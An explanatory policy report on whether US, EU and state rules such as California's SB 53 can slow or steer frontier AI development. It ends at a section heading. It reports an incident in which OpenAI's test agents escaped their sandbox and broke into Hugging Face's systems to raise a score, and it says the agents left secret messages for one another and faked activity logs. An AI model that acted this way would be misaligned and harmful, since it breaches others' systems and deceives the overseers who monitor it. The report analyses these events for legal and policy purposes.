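# Can government regulation still shape the pace of frontier AI development?

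## Frontier developers, the rules on them, and what pace means

Frontier AI regulation, the laws and policies that governments direct at companies training the most capable AI models, is new. California became the first US state to regulate these developers directly when its governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The European Union's duties on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and statutes in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test and into another company's systems. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that by the autumn there were calls from within the industry to slow AI development, which President Trump has resisted.

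A binding rule is a legal duty, and breaking it can bring a fine, a court order or a ban. People disagree about whether such rules can still slow or steer AI development, because the companies often act where the law is absent, unclear or unenforced. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "pace" to mean several different things, and a law can slow one without affecting the others.

### The companies and the stages of a model

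A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In the United States, the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Legislators need a definition that someone can check, so they count the arithmetic operations used in training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later refinement. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,000 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips running constantly at full speed would take about four months.

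Most duties in the California act apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York and Illinois adopted both thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the New York law does not cover a firm that only hosts another company's model or builds an application on it.

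The number of operations used to train a model is only an indirect measure of its ability. A developer that found a way to train with far fewer operations could match frontier models while staying below the threshold. California's legislators warned in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and they told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

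A model typically goes through four stages. In training, engineers adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output. They train it first on a huge body of text, code and images, then on narrower tasks that it is rewarded for completing. In testing, staff and outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, and sometimes loosen the safeguards to see the worst the model could do. In internal deployment, the developer uses the model for its own work, such as writing code and running experiments, before or without offering it to customers. The model may also help build its successor. At release, outsiders get access through an app, a paid programming interface or a download of the weights.

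These stages overlap. Developers test half-trained versions, continue training models that customers already use, and can keep a model in-house for as long as they like. So it matters which stage a rule applies to. The July break-in happened during testing, so a duty that begins at release would not have covered it. OpenAI was running its agents with reduced guardrails in what should have been an isolated environment, and the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

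SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, excluding access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Daily use by all of a company's employees does not meet this definition. Separate provisions of the act cover internal use.

### Statutes, orders, lawsuits and promises

Governments can act on a developer through several kinds of instrument, and they differ in speed and in force.

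A statute is the strongest form of regulation and usually the slowest to enact, and it can demand a lot or a little. California's SB 53 is a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have carried larger penalties and required developers to take steps against misuse of their models by others. SB 53 requires large developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risk, publish the document and follow it.

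An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the administration below. It can be issued overnight, but it can only use powers that existing law gives. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the US attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme. It did not repeal any laws. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Butler has a stake in this dispute, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) partly supports him, since after a year the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. Pressure may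 still have some effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on pending suits from xAI and the Justice Department.

AI developers can be held liable under general law, without any AI statute. Someone harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence, and a prosecutor can apply ordinary hacking law. AB 316, a California statute of 2025, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In the autumn of 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over the July break-in and other incidents. He claimed that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service". This claim is broad because it includes testing and development, which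 most AI-specific duties barely cover, and no court has yet endorsed it in this case. A subpoena compels a company to hand over information but does not establish fault. General law also applies only after harm has occurred, so it can affect the speed of development only through what a company expects to pay.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that no court or agency can enforce as such. The main one is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Such commitments can become law. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily when California's legislators made publication compulsory, on the grounds that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. The Accord's signatories allowed for this too, writing that "it may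 make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

### The rules as they stand in December 2026

The three state laws follow the same template and define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

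Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European and American duties still look alike. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists risk assessments, transparency reports, governance frameworks and incident reporting as common to both. The New York row below follows the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois row follows Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and, on internal use, Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

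| Instrument | Coverage | Stage it reaches | Main duty | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Providers that place such models on the EU market; heavier duties for models with systemic risk | Chiefly release; risk assessment for systemic-risk models starts before release and continues after it | Keep technical documentation; for systemic-risk models, also evaluate and reduce risks and report serious incidents | Yes; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
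| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Internal deployment and release | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; send the state summaries of internal-use risk | Yes; in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models with a connection to New York | Internal deployment and release | As in California, with registration and a 72-hour limit for incident reports | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
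| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Internal deployment and release | Report incidents within 72 hours and summarise internal-use risk; from 2028, publish a framework and undergo a yearly independent audit | Yes; first duties from 1 January 2027, framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Training and deployment | Run internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |

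None of the five instruments caps the size of a training run, makes a developer wait between models, or requires a licence for release. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, so the developer can post the report on launch day, without approval from the state government. Among the American instruments, only the Accord expressly calls for monitoring a model's capabilities during training, and it is the only one that nobody can enforce. It also sets up no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

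SB 53 could affect the pace of development in one way, by penalizing large developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to comply with their own frameworks. If a company's framework said it would stop training when a model crossed some danger threshold, and the company kept training anyway, the attorney general could sue. But the company may also rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act can therefore enforce a slowdown only if the developer has committed to one, and only until the developer removes that commitment.

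Incident reporting under SB 53 is also limited, because three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm. These are death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

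Most of the changes since October have been in New York and in Congress. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week later. Large developers there will file summaries of internal-use risk within 30 days of the end of each quarter, unless they agree another schedule with the state. Illinois has kept to its timetable. On 30 November, FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* still listed SB 315 among the measures due to take effect on New Year's Day. In November the Accord was still a nonbinding pledge and there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*.

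Congress could change the American rules in the table. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would in its original form bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, though Broadband Breakfast had found no full text by the end of the month (*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human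 involvement. Those duties would bring binding federal rules closer to the research process than anything in the table does. The new version is a draft, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

How long a rule lasts is also in dispute. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, attacked a proposal in Congress to suspend state powers for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel on 1 December. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, replied in effect that firms need one standard across 50 states, and that inconsistent standards burden small businesses most. His point is weaker for the laws in the table, which share thresholds and definitions and don't cover small businesses.

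### Four things that a rule might change

Capability pace is how fast the best models improve, whether or not anyone outside the company can use them. The pace of internal use is how quickly a developer starts using new models for its own work, and how much of its research it hands to them. Release pace is how fast new models reach customers or the public. Steering means changing how developers build, test or use models without changing how fast the models improve. One example is a requirement to secure the weights of an unreleased model.

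Suppose a law made every new frontier model wait six months between the end of testing and release, and capability rose steadily by 15 points a year on some index. For the first six months after the law took effect, customers would get no new models. After that, models would arrive as often as before and still improve by 15 points a year, but each would come out six months later than it otherwise would have. The best public model would therefore score 7.5 points below the best model inside the company. Progress inside the company would not slow, because the same data centres would be training the successor and staff would be using the held model from the day it was ready.

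So the hold delays every release but doesn't directly slow development inside the company. It could still affect development indirectly. A developer with nothing new to sell earns less and may have less to spend on its next training run, which would reduce capability pace. But it could also use the chips that would have served customers for research, and it would have its best model to itself for half a year. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, and the answer may well differ between a company funded by subscriptions and one funded by investors or an advertising business.

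A waiting period before a developer may use a new model in research on its successors would restrict internal use but could let the release go ahead on time. A cap on the computing power used in training runs would affect capability pace directly. The state laws in the table instead steer development, by requiring developers to assess, document, disclose and (in Illinois) submit to audits. Any of these steps might take some weeks, and an assessment might turn up something that persuades a company to hold a model back, so steering can also slow development. But the delay would be a by-product of what the company found and decided.

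AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. This is a reasonable argument for disclosure, but it takes the technology's speed as given, so it doesn't address the worry that the speed itself is the problem. The legislators who wrote the three state laws evidently had that worry. On 4 September 2026, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois jointly called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, with independent verification, because AI was likely to advance faster than government could act. They added that an agreement would not replace government action, but their request suggests that their own laws did not already govern the pace.

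### Measuring capability pace, and crediting a law with a change

No single test can track capability over several years, because models sooner or later answer nearly every question on it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which stitches many tests into one scale. The underlying statistical model gives each AI model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a steepness α, and predicts the AI model's score as

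score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

An AI model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score one half, and the further its capability exceeds the difficulty, the closer its score comes to 1. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from recorded results, so two models can be placed on the same scale even if they have no tests in common, provided that other models' results link those tests. The scale's zero point and unit size are conventions. About 24 points separate OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, from its GPT-5, released in August 2025.

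Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, estimates 14 points a year since September 2024. The two estimates are close enough to serve as a baseline.

If the index rose by 12 points in 2027 instead of 15, that alone would not show that the state laws had slowed development. The frontier normally gains 3 points in about ten weeks, so a single flagship model delayed from December to the following March, for any reason, would leave a gap at least that large. The trend can also change without new laws. It steepened in 2024, before any of the rules in the table applied, and whatever steepened it (more computing power, new training methods) could also run short. Developers sometimes pause for their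 own reasons. The index is also less precise at the top of its range. Where an AI model answers almost everything correctly, the curve in the formula is nearly flat, so a large difference in capability produces only a tiny difference in score.

Epoch can also rate only models with test results, which mostly means models that a developer has released or at least described. Under the hypothetical six-month hold, the published index would lag the real frontier by up to 7.5 points, even though capabilities kept improving at the same pace. An observer could easily mistake a change in the pace of releases for a change in the pace of capability gains, and credit a law with slowing development when it had only delayed releases.

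The effect of these rules on the pace of development is hard to measure because there is no good control group. In other fields, an economist would compare firms under a rule with similar firms outside it, but these thresholds single out the firms at the frontier, so the firms outside them are not similar. Comparing states does not work either, since developers offer the same models nationwide, and Davis Wright Tremaine accordingly treats the three state laws as a de facto national standard. Developers abroad are also a poor control group. Many of them keep close behind the leaders by learning from the leaders' models and published results, so a slowdown at the frontier would spread to them. Comparing growth before and after each rule helps little, because European enforcement, the Accord and the New York and Illinois statutes all begin within five months of one another, too close together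 for an annual growth rate to separate their effects.

Release pace is easier to study than capability pace because launches and official orders to withdraw a model have dates. Better evidence for capability pace would be internal records of when a training run started, who stopped it and what reason they gave. The quarterly summaries that California's large developers send to the state come closest, but they cover risk from internal use, so they would reveal speed only indirectly. They are also confidential, since SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The yearly report that the state's emergency office must produce from 1 January 2027 will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

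## What a regulatory grey area is

A regulatory grey area is conduct that no rule clearly permits or forbids, or conduct forbidden by a rule that nobody enforces. A legislature can fill a gap in the law by passing a statute, but a new statute doesn't make a regulator enforce an existing one. So it helps to distinguish these kinds of grey area before asking whether companies escape regulation by working in them.

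### Five kinds and their tests

In the plainest kind of grey area, no rule applies to the conduct. The test is whether a lawyer who knew every fact about the conduct could name a provision that it broke. If a developer handed as much of its research as it could to an unreleased model, the lawyer would probably find none, since no American statute limits that.

Conduct that no specific rule prohibits can still fall in a regulatory grey area, because general duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care, apply to nearly everything a company does. When the conduct is new, nobody knows how those duties apply to it until a court decides a case.

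Sometimes a rule applies but people dispute its meaning. A case falls in this kind of grey area if two competent lawyers who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether the company broke the rule, and no ruling has settled the question. Disputes over copyrighted training data and unpermitted gas turbines began this way.

Conduct can also fall below a rule's threshold. This is the case when changing only an amount, such as the number of operations used in training, the company's revenue or the number of people hurt, would make the rule apply. Strictly speaking, such conduct is lawful under that rule, but it is a grey area because it is the sort of thing the rule is about and because people often disagree about whether the amount fell short.

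A rule may also fail to apply because the conduct is outside its jurisdiction. The test is whether the rule would apply if the same company did the same things with its staff, servers or customers elsewhere. New York's statute, for example, covers only models with a connection to New York.

Finally, conduct may clearly break a rule that goes unenforced because the responsible body lacks the power, staff or will to act. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but by design the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so a provider that ignored them in the meantime did not risk a Commission fine.

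One event can fall into several of these categories at once, because several rules may bear on it.

### Avoidance, evasion and defiance

A company avoids a rule by arranging its conduct to fall outside it, evades a rule by breaking it and hiding the breach, and defies a rule by breaking it openly. These terms describe the company's behaviour, regardless of how good the rule is.

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold in California's SB 53. If it trims the run to 9.9 × 10^25, it avoids the act. If it goes ahead but records a false, lower figure to escape its duties, it evades the act. If it goes ahead, admits the true figure and refuses to publish the transparency report that the act requires at release, it defies the act. Only evasion and defiance are unlawful, because a developer that trims its run never meets the condition that triggers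 the duties. Its motive makes no difference, so a rival that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 to save electricity would be in the same legal position.

Legislators can make avoidance harder. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue and later fine-tuning, so a company can't get under its thresholds just by splitting itself or its training run in two. Avoidance is also risky when a rule's meaning is disputed. A company that relies on a narrow reading and loses in court has broken the law, even if it acted openly and in good faith.

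If a rule already applies to a company, ignoring it is evasion or defiance rather than avoidance, even if the rule is rarely or never enforced.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. The models apparently broke into Hugging Face's systems to get a better score, and no human told them to. Only one of the models had been publicly released at the time. The two carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico report quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators.

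SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a hearing on 10 August that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He added that the state had learned of this and similar incidents from voluntary disclosures.

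The definition has four parts, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. Three of them require actual harm:

- access to, or tampering with or theft of, a model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury";
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", with its bar of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage;
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".

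No injuries from the agents have been reported, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. An intrusion that cost its victim $900 million and hurt no one would not meet these three parts either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that the act left "gaping holes". She said loss of control required 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, but under the statute a single injury is enough. Her complaint still holds for most cyberattacks, because stealing data rarely injures anyone.

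The fourth part, which is harder to dismiss, covers cases in which a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". "This behavior" most naturally refers to deceiving the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its test to bring out skill at hacking. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

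There is also evidence of deception. Mission Local reported that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, citing an investigation by METR, a research nonprofit that OpenAI had given access. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that a test without the usual safeguards invites all sorts of misbehaviour, or that faked logs in a hacking test do not show a higher risk of mass death. The second reply is stronger, because "materially increased" is a matter of judgement and the act gives no scale for it. Snow gave his view before METR published its findings in late August. In September a spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but it does not settle whether the faked logs made this incident reportable.

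So the break-in fell below the threshold on three parts of the definition. The reading of the fourth is disputed, and the state resolved it in OpenAI's favour. SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own published safety framework, which must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. If OpenAI's framework promised controls that the company did not maintain during the tests, it may have broken the act even if it did not have to report the incident to the state.

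Those internal facts are difficult to establish, partly because of the reporting threshold. METR and Redwood Research, the other outside group that OpenAI let in, examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated. A company can set such terms when it discloses voluntarily. It is also unknown how many similar incidents there have been. Anthropic looked for its own only after reading about OpenAI's. Its cyber threats policy manager, Kyla Guru, told the August hearing that the company had found three after searching about 141,000 test logs. Meta also disclosed an incident. The other developers have not disclosed any, which might mean that they had none or that they did not look.

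Computer-crime law fits the event badly for a different reason. The law firm Foley Hoag pointed out in a commentary on Mondaq that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that it would probably have been a crime if a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose.

British law raises the same difficulty, according to another legal commentary on Mondaq. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers recklessness about the harm an act might do, and it counts "causing an act to be done" as doing an act. But it still requires a human who knowingly caused an unauthorised act against someone else's computer, and the people running the test apparently did not know that one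 was taking place.

Evidence that OpenAI had earlier warnings would help a civil claimant more than a prosecutor. Snow testified that the company had detected similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack and had not managed to fix it. Running agents despite knowing that they sometimes break out may well be negligent, since negligence depends on what a careful company would have done, but it is not the same as intending a break-in. Foley Hoag thought negligence was the better fit, because OpenAI chose to disable the filters and the environment failed to contain the agents. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reported that California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, rests at least partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law.

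In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to cover models that are still in training or evaluation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted developers to monitor such models for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls "and compromise the third party’s confidential information". This would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but read literally, the "and" would exclude an agent that took over someone's server without touching anything confidential. The threshold would move from bodily injury to confidentiality, and some conduct would still fall just below it.

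### A safety framework with two readings

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, led to a dispute more purely about meaning. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, ranks models by risk. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said this was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. Within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These were meant to guard against misbehaviour by the model itself, for instance deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the group was alleging that OpenAI had broken the law.

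OpenAI denied it. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified the intent in the safety report that came out with the model. The report stated that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The two readings are:

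- Midas Project: if cyber risk is high, the safeguards are required.
- OpenAI: if cyber risk is high and the model has long-range autonomy, the safeguards are required.

Both sides accepted that cyber risk was high. Under the Midas Project's reading, that was enough to make the missing safeguards a breach, whereas OpenAI's reading also required the model to be autonomous. OpenAI's defence therefore depended on its claim that the model was not autonomous, as well as on its reading of the wording. It based that claim on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world's benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

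Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Even if they were, OpenAI wrote them, and courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A court might treat a safety framework the same way, since otherwise a developer would gain by drafting vaguely. But a developer that feared this would put fewer promises in its framework, and SB 53 lets it do so. According to a California Assembly analysis (2025), the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

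Good faith would protect OpenAI only in part. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance with a framework, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The separate duty to comply has no such exemption in its text, so an honest misreading could still be a breach.

There was no official ruling on the dispute. California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on any investigation, or confirm or deny that one existed. Six months later, Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was still unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

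The disputed rule need not have delayed OpenAI much, because the company could have amended the framework before the launch, as the act allows. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because the act requires companies only to choose a safety plan, be honest about it and follow it until they change it.

### Models used only inside the company, under EU law

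The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on "providers", and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market. Article 3 defines this as first making the model available there, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. If a developer in San Francisco lets only its own staff use a model, it has not supplied the model to anyone, so on these definitions alone the Act does not apply.

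Recital 97 in the Act's preamble complicates this. It says that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, as long as the use does not affect people's rights. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines count internal use as placing the model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU.

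Some cases are then fairly easy. If an unreleased model screens every message that European customers send to a chatbot, and the chatbot could not run safely without it, the internal use looks essential to the service. If the model only runs experiments for a research team in California, its use probably isn't essential. The Act also separately exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

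The difficult case is a model that writes most of the code for products Europeans use, or helps train the next model they will use. A lawyer for the developer would say that the model was useful but not essential, because human engineers could have done the work more slowly. The Commission might answer that the product would not exist in its present form without the model. Neither the recital nor the guidelines define "essential". A recital helps courts interpret an act but creates no duties of its own, and the guidelines give only the Commission's view, which the EU's Court of Justice could reject.

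A developer's duties also depend on whether it eventually releases the model. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and the provider should assess systemic risk throughout that life. A developer that intends to sell a model in Europe therefore has duties while the model is still in-house, but one that never intends to sell it may have none, even if both use identical systems for identical work.

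The break-in at Hugging Face involved both a released model and an internal one. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, though Mondaq notes that whether the break-in was "serious" under the Act depends on its consequences. The released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could fall under that duty if OpenAI offered it in the EU. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI described to California's legislators as internal-only and deactivated after the incident. OpenAI could plausibly say that this model never had a provider under the Act.

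This gap exists partly because the Act's meaning is disputed and partly because its territorial scope is limited, and it affects the pace of capability development more than most gaps do. A developer can use its best model to speed up research on the next one without placing either on the EU market. The Act would apply to the successor if the company later sold it there, but by then the research would be over.

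### Gains that a count of training operations misses

Regulators chose training compute as a threshold when the main way to improve a model was to pretrain a bigger one on more data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why this was convenient. Large pretraining runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which officials can track. Researchers could also roughly predict a model's performance from the size of the run, and the few companies able to afford such runs were the ones regulators most wanted to watch.

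Caputo wrote in early 2025, when several leading developers had reportedly found their latest big pretraining runs disappointing. Some researchers blamed a shortage of good text, but others disagreed. Meanwhile, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were scoring better on tests. Caputo worried that capability would keep rising while the number in the law stopped tracking it.

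Whether a compute threshold misses a gain depends on where the gain comes from. Gains from further training after pretraining are the easy case, since SB 53 expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results. If a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then spends 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the act covers the model. Caputo thought that "cumulative" compute in Article 51 of the EU Act would have to be read quite broadly to include such methods. Recital 111 of that Act makes this reading easier to support than he feared, because it includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

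The operations a model uses to answer questions don't count toward its training total. If a developer lets a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations reason for twenty times as long on each problem, it may solve problems it used to fail, but its training total is still 9 × 10^25. Software that lets a model run code, search files or divide a job among many copies of itself may also improve its results without adding to the total.

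SB 53 leaves a partial gap for models that learn from stronger ones. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, giving it some of the large model's skill with a fraction of the computing operations. SB 53 counts the computing used for the original training run and later modifications, but does not mention the computing used to produce the training data.

For the leading companies this may not matter much at present, because one model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But most of the duties apply only to the models above the threshold. Under SB 53, a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report critical incidents that involve its smaller models. At the August hearing, Guru said that one of the models in Anthropic's three incidents was not a frontier model, and she raised the possibility of lowering the threshold. She did not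 say how many operations were used to train it. Still, if a model that its own developer does not consider a frontier model can break into a real company's systems, the number of training operations is a poor guide to which models can do harm.

A lower threshold would cover more models, including many harmless ones. In the EU, the Commission can instead designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but only the legislature can enact it.

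### What developers exploited and what legislators left open

A developer exploits a grey area only if it chooses its conduct with the grey area in mind and gains something by it. Only some of the four cases meet that standard.

| Case | Kind of grey area | Did a developer exploit it? | What did the legislature leave open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Below a threshold; disputed meaning on deception; no clear fit with computer crime | No evidence that OpenAI planned the test around the law | Reporting of cyberattacks that injure nobody |
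| GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed meaning | Probably, if there was a grey area at all | The content and clarity of safety frameworks |
| Internal use under the EU Act | Disputed meaning; outside the jurisdiction | Possible, but no known case | Models that a developer never sells in the EU |
| Compute thresholds | Below a threshold | Possible, but no known case | Longer reasoning, added tools and much learning from stronger models |

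The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is the only case that shows a developer choosing between readings of a rule and releasing a model under the one that suited it. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI broke a binding rule. Evasion is a poor description, because OpenAI published its interpretation with the model. Calling it defiance would require that OpenAI knew its reading was wrong, and no public evidence shows that it did.

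California's legislators had some warning of the reporting gap they left open. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can test the claim because the bill never took effect. But SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down, and SB 53 requires neither. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, legislators also removed third-party auditing from SB 53 itself before it passed. Eight members of Congress had called the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical", and Governor Newsom's office now says he signed SB 53 as a law the state could update as threats changed.

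The legislature would have to change the definition in SB 53 for a cyberattack that injures no one to count as bodily injury. Prosecuting OpenAI harder would not be enough. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the duty already exists, and the attorney general could ask a court what the framework means without waiting for a new law.

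## Acting before the law is settled

A company that finds the law unclear can ask what it means and wait for an answer, or it can go ahead and argue about it later. Many technology companies have gone ahead, often under the slogan "move fast". Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Legislatures, agencies and courts take years to deal with a new product, and a company can launch one in months.
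2. A company that grows during those years gains users, money and political allies.
3. By the time officials act, undoing what the company has built costs them more than accepting it.
4. So a company does better by acting first than by waiting for permission.

This argument is about what benefits a company, so a company can find it persuasive whatever it thinks of the law in question. The argument fails if officials can act quickly, if growth doesn't win the company support, or if officials can easily undo what the company has done. But a company that only needed time might gain by acting first even if it later loses the legal dispute.

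### Where the argument comes from

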